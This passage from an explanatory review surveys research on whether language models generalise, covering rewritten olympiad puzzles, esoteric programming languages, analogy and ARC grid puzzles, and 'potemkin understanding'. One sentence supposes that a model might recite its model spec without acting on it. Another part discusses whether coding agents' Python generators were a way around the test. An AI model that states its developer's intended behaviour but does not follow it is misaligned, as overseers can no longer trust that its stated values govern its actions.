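The large losses on Japanese and Finnish don't settle the matter either. Models know languages with a lot of online text best, but those languages also tend to get the most convenient tokens, so rewriting removes both advantages at once. GPT-4o's success without context is better evidence that knowledge plays a part. The swapped operators in the previous section show that models can also fail badly when every symbol is familiar, though that test used programs rather than puzzles.

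*LingOly-TOO* already contains the material for a sharper test of whether tokenization affects scores. Each puzzle has up to six rewritings, which all hide the language and need the same solution steps but probably break into different numbers of tokens. If a model does worse on the rewritings with more tokens, knowledge of the language can't be the reason. Scores do vary between rewritings, and a few rewritings of Navajo and Tadaksahak puzzles even raised them. If token counts explain much of this variation, then part of the gap between original and rewritten puzzles comes from how the text is split, and that part doesn't show that the model can't work out the grammar.

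## Writing programs in unfamiliar languages

Rewriting an olympiad puzzle changes only the spelling of a language, but moving from Python to a rare programming language changes both the symbols and the basic operations available to the programmer. Loops, conditions and stored values still work on the same principles. A model that has learned from a vast number of Python programs has few examples to imitate in the rare language, and the tester can check its program by running it.

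In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra (2026) collected these counts in *EsoLang-Bench* for a test that uses five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors never meant for practical work.

### The same loop in Brainfuck and Python

Brainfuck has eight commands. A program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and `,` and `.` read and print one character. Square brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is zero.

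The program `[->+<]` adds one cell to the next. If *a* is the current cell and *b* is the one to its right, it matches this Python loop:

| Brainfuck | Python |
|---|---|
| `[` | `while a != 0:` |
| `-` | `a = a - 1` |
| `>+` | `b = b + 1` |
| `<]` | (go back and test `a` again) |

If the cells start at 3 and 4, the loop runs three times and leaves 0 and 7.

Adding two numbers that a user types in is much harder in Brainfuck, though it takes one short line in Python. Brainfuck reads one character at a time, and the character "5" arrives as its code number, 53. A cell can't hold more than 255, so a program that adds 999 and 1 must keep each digit in its own cell and carry when a digit reaches ten, as in column addition on paper.

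### Writing from the documentation

*EsoLang-Bench* has 80 problems, from printing "Hello World" to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Besides Brainfuck, models must solve them in four other languages:

- Befunge-98, which lays out commands on a two-dimensional grid
- Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks
- Unlambda, which has functions but no variables
- Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays, with "a big big cat" standing for the number 4

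A program counts as correct only if it passes all six of a problem's tests. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which solved 9 of 80 problems (11 percent) in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback on its errors. No model solved any problem outside the easiest group of 20. In Python and JavaScript, the models scored 99 to 100 percent on the same problems.

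Worked examples made almost no difference. Across all languages, models wrote 26 correct programs in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 with three solved examples in the prompt. In an earlier experiment, however, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, raised accuracy in a language called Pyth from 17 to 31 percent by adding verified solutions to similar problems. Pyth derives from Python, so Sharma and Chopra suggest that those examples let models reuse what they had learned about Python. The choice of examples may also matter, since Sharma and Chopra used the same few easy programs every time.

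The models' Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave wrong output, while none of their Whitespace programs ran because the models kept including visible characters. Whitespace normally ignores these characters, but the interpreter (the program that runs the code) apparently rejected them. The worked examples for Whitespace include three of the test's own problems, so the models should have been able to solve those by copying. Their score of zero in Whitespace therefore looks more like trouble producing invisible text than trouble with loops and conditions.

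### Adding an interpreter and a place to work

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands over many steps (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session per language, keeping its files between problems. It could run its programs on its own test inputs any number of times, and it had three chances per problem to pass six hidden tests.

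These are the percentages of problems each agent solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
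| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

These counts changed by at most two problems when every agent repeated the test twice in each language. The same six agents all score between 73 and 80 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects.

More chances to run code helped only some agents. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of interpreter runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited. Opus did better with more runs, but Haiku stayed near zero on Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

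### A program that writes the program

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents mostly stopped writing in the target language. They wrote Python programs whose output was Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique known as metaprogramming. A much simplified piece of such a generator might be:

```python
def add(a, b):
    go_to(a); emit("[-")
    go_to(b); emit("+")
    go_to(a); emit("]")
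```

`emit` writes out Brainfuck symbols, and `go_to` calculates how many `>` or `<` symbols are needed to move the pointer to the correct cell. If *a* is cell 0, the function produces `[->+<]` when *b* is cell 1 and `[->>>+<<<]` when *b* is cell 3. The agent no longer has to count cells itself, and once `add` works, the agent can reuse it in every later problem.

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, the longest being 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers. Opus's first submission, of 1,884 characters, failed. Its second, of 24,500 characters, passed every test. This second program came from a generator that stored numbers digit by digit, with a separate cell for the sign.

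Sharma and colleagues describe the failed program as handwritten and treat the switch to a generator as a response to failure. But their appendix includes a transcript that leads to a program of the same length, 24,500 characters, in which Opus starts writing a generator as soon as it sees the problem, "to handle this and future problems". The failure in that transcript came from the first version of the generator, which couldn't handle large or negative numbers.

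To find out how much the generators mattered, the researchers banned them. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. When the researchers allowed generators but chose the language for writing them, the Brainfuck results held up well:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
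| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

So the agents needed a familiar language to build with, but it didn't have to be Python. The size of the drop without one is less certain, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which the agents also normally used to run the interpreter. If the agents could no longer test their programs freely, that caused some of the drop.

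The researchers then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. Some prompts described it in words: write a generator, store numbers as digits, test widely, and fix the generator instead of its output. Others added a small code library drawn from the strong agents' sessions, without any solved problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
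|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle agents had the right idea but couldn't write the code needed to carry it out. That fits the Brainfuck results, where the library supplied the hardest parts, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Because the library did this, Sonnet's 64 is weak evidence that Sonnet could adapt to Brainfuck on its own.

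The Befunge-98 results are more puzzling, because the library's only code was a simulator of the language and the agents could already run the official interpreter. Still, GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the library, up from 15. Perhaps reading the simulator's code gave it a more precise understanding of each command than the reference card in its prompt did.

### One model in both studies

It would be easy to read the two studies as a jump from 11 percent to nearly 100 in three months. But GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took part in both, so progress in models can't explain its improvement. These are the problems it solved out of 80:

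| Conditions | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 5 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Full agent, generators banned | 29 | – | – | – |
| Full agent | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Several things changed between the second row and the last. The agent could run unlimited experiments, keep its files from one problem to the next, and write generators, and it had different reference material. The first study showed the model the expected output of every test and the second didn't, so the feedback was worse in that respect. The Brainfuck results suggest that generators account for most of the improvement but not all of it, since GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems without them, compared with 5 in the earlier study.

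Whitespace is the clearest case. Sharma and Chopra had attributed the scores of zero on Whitespace to the scarcity of Whitespace code in training data. GPT-5.4 later solved all 80 problems, presumably with the same training, so scarcity can't have been enough to stop it. Opus began its Whitespace session by writing an 84-line generator, which spares an agent from typing invisible characters. But Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that agents solved Whitespace without generators and that banning them hardly affected the results, so it isn't clear how much the generators mattered.

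An experiment with a more practical language better separates the effects of different tools. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 standard Python exercises into Cangjie, a general-purpose language that the Chinese company Huawei released in June 2024. They tested three models with different amounts of help and scored them by the percentage of exercises solved.

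| Model | No help | Repeated searches of the documentation | Searching, browsing and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 47 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 53 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 66 | 82 |

Shen and colleagues also removed tools one at a time. Qwen3-Max lost 20 points when it couldn't run code. It also lost 20 points when it could run code but couldn't search the documentation by meaning. A low score from a single prompt can therefore reflect missing information or feedback as much as a failure to extend what the model knows about programming.

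### Avoiding the language or extending the concept

One can read the generators as a way around the test. The agents worked out most of each solution in Python, which they are extremely good at, and used the generators to produce the Brainfuck. When they had to write Brainfuck themselves, they solved only about a third of the problems. On this reading, the high scores show skill at using Python and finding shortcuts.

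Building a translator can also be read as a way of extending a concept. Human programmers do the same when they write a compiler, a program that translates code from one language into another. A translator works only if its author understands the target language, because any mistake about the pointer or the brackets will make the output wrong.

The second reading fits the details better. The generator finishes its work before the tests begin, so it never sees the numbers that the Brainfuck program will have to add. Python's own arithmetic and its own "if" can't make those decisions. The agent has to work out how to build an "if" from Brainfuck's loops, and how to carry a digit using cells that only count up and down. That means expressing familiar concepts through unfamiliar parts, which is what the probe asks for. It doesn't show that the agent can write long Brainfuck programs by hand,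 but few people would ask that of a programmer. (How far success with tools should count as understanding in general is a separate question.)

The agents may still have recalled the design of their generators, since hobbyists have published programs that compile other languages into Brainfuck. The generators by Opus and GPT-5.4 have the same basic structure, with named cells, a record of the pointer's position and helpers for copying values. They could have a common source, or the problem may lead any competent programmer to that design. Public Brainfuck code is rare compared with Python, but there is enough of it that nobody can rule out a common source.

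### Hard by design

A more basic problem is that the languages' inventors made them difficult on purpose, so a low score may reflect a language's difficulty more than its rarity. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and made new discoveries in algorithms, so difficulty alone shouldn't push scores close to zero. This reply is weak because skill at hard mathematics doesn't show that a 24,500-character program is easy to write without a mistake. There is also no human score for comparison, although one of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation.

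The later results count against rarity as the main cause. Brainfuck has far more public code than the other three languages in the second study, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents. Sonnet solved 70 percent of the problems in Shakespeare, which has 11 tagged projects, but 15 percent in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. How awkward a language is to build with seems to matter more than how often a model has seen it. Both papers suggest testing models on a new language that none of them has seen, and Sharma and Chopra add that it should be as complex as a known one.

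### A language invented for the test

Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Without Semantics*, came close to this with PyLang, a small language they invented. It looks like JavaScript, with curly brackets and semicolons, but it has no "for" loops and almost no built-in functions. To add up the items in a list, a programmer has to write a "while" loop instead of calling `sum(a)` as in Python.

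The team gave models the full specification and 352 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58 percent in PyLang and 87.5 percent in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 51 percent in PyLang. Part of Sonnet's drop comes from the missing functions, which make programs longer. But on the 238 problems that hardly need those functions, Sonnet still scored 28 percentage points lower in PyLang. Since PyLang isn't hard in the way Brainfuck is, this is better evidence that unfamiliarity itself lowers performance.

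The prompt made a large difference too. With the specification alone, Sonnet solved 16.5 percent. Adding short code samples, such as one showing how to turn typed characters into a number, raised this to 40 percent. Adding the rule that PyLang doesn't allow expressions such as `arr[i][j]` for looking up an item in a table raised it to 58 percent. The models often used "for" loops and functions that PyLang lacks, even though the prompt listed them as unavailable. Models made a similar mistake in programs with swapped operators, where they sometimes went back to the operators' old meanings.

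Sonnet usually seems to have known which algorithm to use. Another model compared Sonnet's solutions and judged that they used the same algorithm in PyLang as in Python 79 percent of the time, about the same rate as between Python and Java. For the problems Sonnet solved only in Python, the figure was 77 percent. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models understand the algorithms but can't reliably express them in the new language. Many short problems have one obvious method, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds, but it does suggest that most of the mistakes were in the details of the code.

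Extra training helped with syntax more than with correctness. After fine-tuning on 2,250 solved problems, the largest model in the experiment, Qwen3 32B, made syntax errors in 2.5 percent of its PyLang programs, down from 77 percent. It solved 47 percent of the problems, while a copy fine-tuned on Python solutions to the same problems solved 64 percent in Python.

None of these models could run their PyLang code before answering, so the results are comparable to those of the first *EsoLang-Bench* study, not the second. GPT-5.4 went from solving 5 Brainfuck problems to solving 79 once it had a full set of tools, and a PyLang score of 51 percent might also rise sharply.

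The public *EsoLang-Bench* problems can show almost no improvement in models newer than GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 missed only one of 320 as an agent. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and more every six months. The amount of text an agent uses to reach an answer may now be a more useful measure. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five recent models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml on problems of matched difficulty. Agents now work well in many languages, but they used very different amounts of text, and in the less familiar languages they repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile.

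## Carrying a pattern into new material

In an analogy problem, the solver has to find a pattern, often from a single example, and then apply it to different objects. This differs from moving a loop from Python to Brainfuck, where the programmer already knows what a loop is. Researchers have tested language models on analogy problems that use strings of letters and grids of coloured squares.

### If abc becomes abd

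If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? The usual answer is *ijl*, because the last letter seems to have changed to the next one in the alphabet. But "change the last letter to *d*" also fits the example and gives *ijd*. Strictly, there is no single correct answer, so testers mark as correct the one that follows the more abstract rule.

Someone who has seen many puzzles of this kind could answer *ijl* out of habit. A tester can make that habit give the wrong answer by shuffling the alphabet. Suppose *l* and *t* trade places, so the alphabet runs *i j k t m n* and, further on, *r s l u v*. The rule that changes *abc* to *abd* is the same, but *t* now comes after *k*, so *ijk* becomes *ijt*. A solver who slips back to the ordinary alphabet will answer *ijl*, just as one who slips back to base 10 will write 89 for the base-9 sum.

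### The dispute over counting

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. Some problems included what they call generalizations, where the second string differs from the first in more than its letters, for example by running backwards, doubling every letter or using numbers. GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds of a correct answer by about half and the students' odds by about a third. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without training on such problems.

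Critics then tried shuffled alphabets. Hodel and West found in their *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 did badly with these while people still did well. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar drop in February 2024.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to both that April in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letters' positions, which language models do poorly. In one such alphabet, *bfzt* becomes *bfzn*, and the solver has to change *pdic* in the same way. The letters of *bfzt* are in positions 6 to 9, and the *n* that replaces *t* is in position 10. *pdic* occupies positions 21 to 24, so the solver should replace *c* with the letter in position 25, which gives *pdis*.

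To test this explanation, Webb and colleagues compared 196 people with two versions of GPT-4. The ordinary version did significantly worse than the people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as the people, and it came up with the idea of looking up the letters' positions on its own. The researchers conceded that people don't need code for these problems, but concluded that GPT-4's weakness was in counting, not analogy.

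However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The researchers told the ordinary version to give only the answer, while the version with code usually worked through the problem in writing first. Either difference could explain the improvement. The researchers also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, too few to rule out a gap of several points between its score and people's.

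Lewis and Mitchell (2024) published a fuller study that November, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and rejected the counting argument. They point out that solving the *pdic* problem only requires seeing which letter comes after *c*. They tested models on this by asking for the letter before or after a given one. Without using code, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97 percent of the time. Trouble finding neighbouring letters therefore can't explain much of its failure on the simplest problems, although that step may be harder within a longer problem than on its own.

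The study used 28 shuffled alphabets and several made of symbols. On problems with no generalizations, people averaged 75 percent across all the alphabets, and their accuracy hardly varied between kinds. GPT-4 averaged 45 percent and did especially badly with symbols. The gap between them was smaller on harder problems. With three generalizations, people averaged 26 percent and GPT-4 20 percent, and both did poorly even in the ordinary alphabet. People's accuracy also fell substantially when a problem combined symbols with one generalization.

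Lewis and Mitchell also altered another puzzle from the original study, in which the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid of numbers. In a simple case, the rows read 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a gap. They either moved the gap to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Usual layout | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
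| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Replacing the digits made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on those particular digits. Moving the gap lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though the model could identify where the gap was. Difficulty with counting through an alphabet can't explain this drop. The models may have done so much worse with the gap elsewhere because the usual layout puts the answer last, where a model can supply it by continuing the text.

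Neither side tested models trained to reason at length before answering, so their results reveal little about current ones.

### Puzzles grouped by concept

In a grid puzzle, the solver also has to decide what the objects are. François Chollet introduced the best-known set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.

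Many ARC tasks are hard, and a single task can combine several ideas, so it may not be clear from a failure which idea the solver lacks. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell offered simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, or 480 test grids in total. A solver who grasps "inside" should be able to use it whether the task is to recolour the objects inside a frame or to remove them.

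### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also get the right grid by following a rule the designers didn't intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens when OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attempt ConceptARC. Each model had to state its rule along with its answer. The team judged whether the rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them. They also judged rules that people had written for an earlier study in the same way.

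In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the arbitrary digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude picked the second-smallest of the digits that appeared least often, which happened to be right.

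When o3 received the grids as text and could run Python, it got 75.6 percent of the answers right, compared with 73.0 percent for people. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. Excluding the rules that the team couldn't classify raises the figure for people to 9 percent.

The detailed results suggest that the choice of rule affects accuracy. o3's answer was right about 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. This gap is what one would expect if such shortcuts carry over badly to new grids, though harder puzzles may also lead to both shortcuts and mistakes.

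The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't use the order of the digits as a clue. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts. A model's rules also varied between attempts. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, all three rules fell into the same category for only about 55 percent of the grids. A shortcut on one attempt therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the intended concept.

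The models did much worse when the grids were given as pictures instead of text. o3's accuracy fell to 29.2 percent, though it gave the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the grids. Gemini got 5.8 percent right and gave the intended rule for 23.5 percent. The models often got the grid's size wrong, so some of their wrong answers came from errors in reading or drawing the grid rather than from missing the pattern. Accuracy alone overstated how well the models found the intended rules on text and understated it on pictures.

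Three test grids per task are also too few to show whether a model can apply a rule reliably. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best of the eight open reasoning models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93 percent of the tasks but all ten on only 23 percent. A single grid, whether right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has the rule. A model that has the rule but occasionally slips may well get at least one of ten grids wrong.

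The form of the answer matters too. In the original puzzles, the answer was often just a row or column of squares, and o3 got 80 percent of the counting questions right, compared with 61 percent for people. In the new set, the solver has to draw the count as coloured bars or stripes over the original grid. Qwen3.5-27B got 33 percent on counting, its lowest score for any concept. The scores come from different models, but Mondorf and colleagues also suspect that drawing the count this way made their version harder.

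### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's original puzzles are now known as ARC-AGI-1. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20 percent on them until 2024. After that year's competition, a preview version of o3 scored 88 percent at its high-effort setting on 100 tasks that were not public.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles in the same format. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on hidden puzzles in the 2026 competition, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of an open model write and test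 programs that transform the grids, and another step then inspects the solutions and revises the answers.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. In the altered physics worlds described earlier, the models were told to find the law.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score within six months. These are some of the results and approximate total costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation behind the benchmark published in September 2026:

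| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,100 | 98.4% for $19,300 |

More reasoning usually made the test cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish the games.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Similar changes had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

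*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the higher score to the setup, because the adapter gives the model access to its earlier thinking, not to the rules of the games. A person playing the same game would also remember their reasoning. The lower score is still informative because it also reflects how well the model chooses what to write down.

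Astra probably did not succeed by blind trial and error. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and ARC Prize observed it writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to plan its moves.

### What high scores on the first version showed

o3's score of 88 percent is good evidence that a model could find rules for puzzles it hadn't seen, since the test puzzles were not public. It is weaker evidence that the model would do as well in another format or on harder puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that models can overfit even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles once training data targets them.

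Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "?". Over two runs, its average accuracy on the public puzzles fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits, though awkward tokens may also have contributed.

Someone who understands a rule should also be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the examples from each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle and asked them to use the rule in five other ways:

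- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved between 63 and 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21 to 58 percent. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63 percent, but passed all five tests on 39 percent of the puzzles. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73 percent in the ordinary way and passed all five on 21 percent.

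Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes. To separate this effect from a narrow grasp of the rule, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2 percent when given one kind of test five times. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like general unreliability, and varying the tests exposed only a few more.

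The researchers also made 50 new puzzles, on which each of the five models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 percent of the time. At least one team member other than its author had solved each puzzle in the ordinary way, but the researchers did not measure how often people pass all five tests. They set the models to low reasoning effort, and all five are older than GPT-6 Astra.

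## Comparing a model's answers with its explanations and inner workings

Someone who understands a rule can usually both use it and explain it, so researchers have compared models' explanations with their answers. They have also trained models on related tasks to see what the models assume when information is missing, and examined the numbers that models compute while producing an answer. Some of these checks support the results of altered tasks, and others conflict with them.

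### Defining a concept and then using it

GPT-4o could correctly explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it tried to write in this scheme, its words didn't rhyme, and it then correctly judged that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, impressive fronts with nothing behind them.

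Their definition starts from how exams work. An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but this is enough to test people because they misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any person who agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but departs from *f*\* elsewhere. Kripke's example of two arithmetic rules that agree on numbers below 57 shows that no finite exam can rule out potemkin understanding by logic alone. Exams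 work for people because people misunderstand concepts in limited ways, but models may misunderstand them in other ways.

The experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They then classified examples, generated new ones under set conditions, and edited examples to make them fit or not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing gets 50 percent wrong, the researchers doubled the share so that guessing scores 1.

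| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time, so the failures came almost entirely in using the concepts.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. The objection is fair for classification, where the models got about 28 percent of the questions wrong. But the critique also halves the figures for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. The models failed 40 percent of those questions.

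The critique is more persuasive about people. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may be a poor keystone even for them. People can also apply rules that they can't state. Most of the children in Berko's experiment could form "wugs", though few four-year-olds could have stated the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same questions.

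Larger keystone sets, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, improved later performance only modestly. However, a concept counted as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly would do so only about 35 percent of the time.

Some failures may also have other causes. Slant rhymes depend on sound, which a model that processes text as tokens may misjudge even if it can state the rule. For psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Readers could reasonably disagree with some of those labels.

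To avoid relying on outside labels, the researchers also had each model produce an example or non-example of a concept and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases and o3-mini in less than 2 percent. In another test, models wrote new questions about concepts they had got right in a standard exam, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time. In one published example, a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. A model that understands what a cousin is could still make this mistake by miscounting generations.

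Altered tasks show a similar gap between stating a rule and using it. GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. A model might likewise recite its model spec, the document that describes how its developer wants it to behave, without acting on it. The results for reasoning models are less consistent. On programs with swapped operators, some models trained to reason at length did far better than models without that training. But DeepSeek-R1, which had such training, was only a little better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying examples and was worse at editing them. Perhaps step-by-step work helps more with running a program than with recognizing a sunk cost fallacy. Researchers would need to give current models and people the same questions to tell how much of the gap remains and whether only models have it.

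### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

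Researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable values on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of the planets and sun in one solar system. The network predicted the next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), so it would pass a test that changed only the numbers.

The researchers then measured the network's inductive bias, which is the way a learner fills in answers that its examples leave open. Their method has five steps:

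1. Choose a theory and list the facts that matter under it, known as the state. For Newton's theory, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the right output depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on a few examples of each task.
4. Record what each copy predicts for new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across all the copies, as they do for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the state directly.

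The last step compares patterns of predictions because a few examples don't determine a single right answer for every new input. When the number of states is limited, as in a board game, the method gives two scores:

- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
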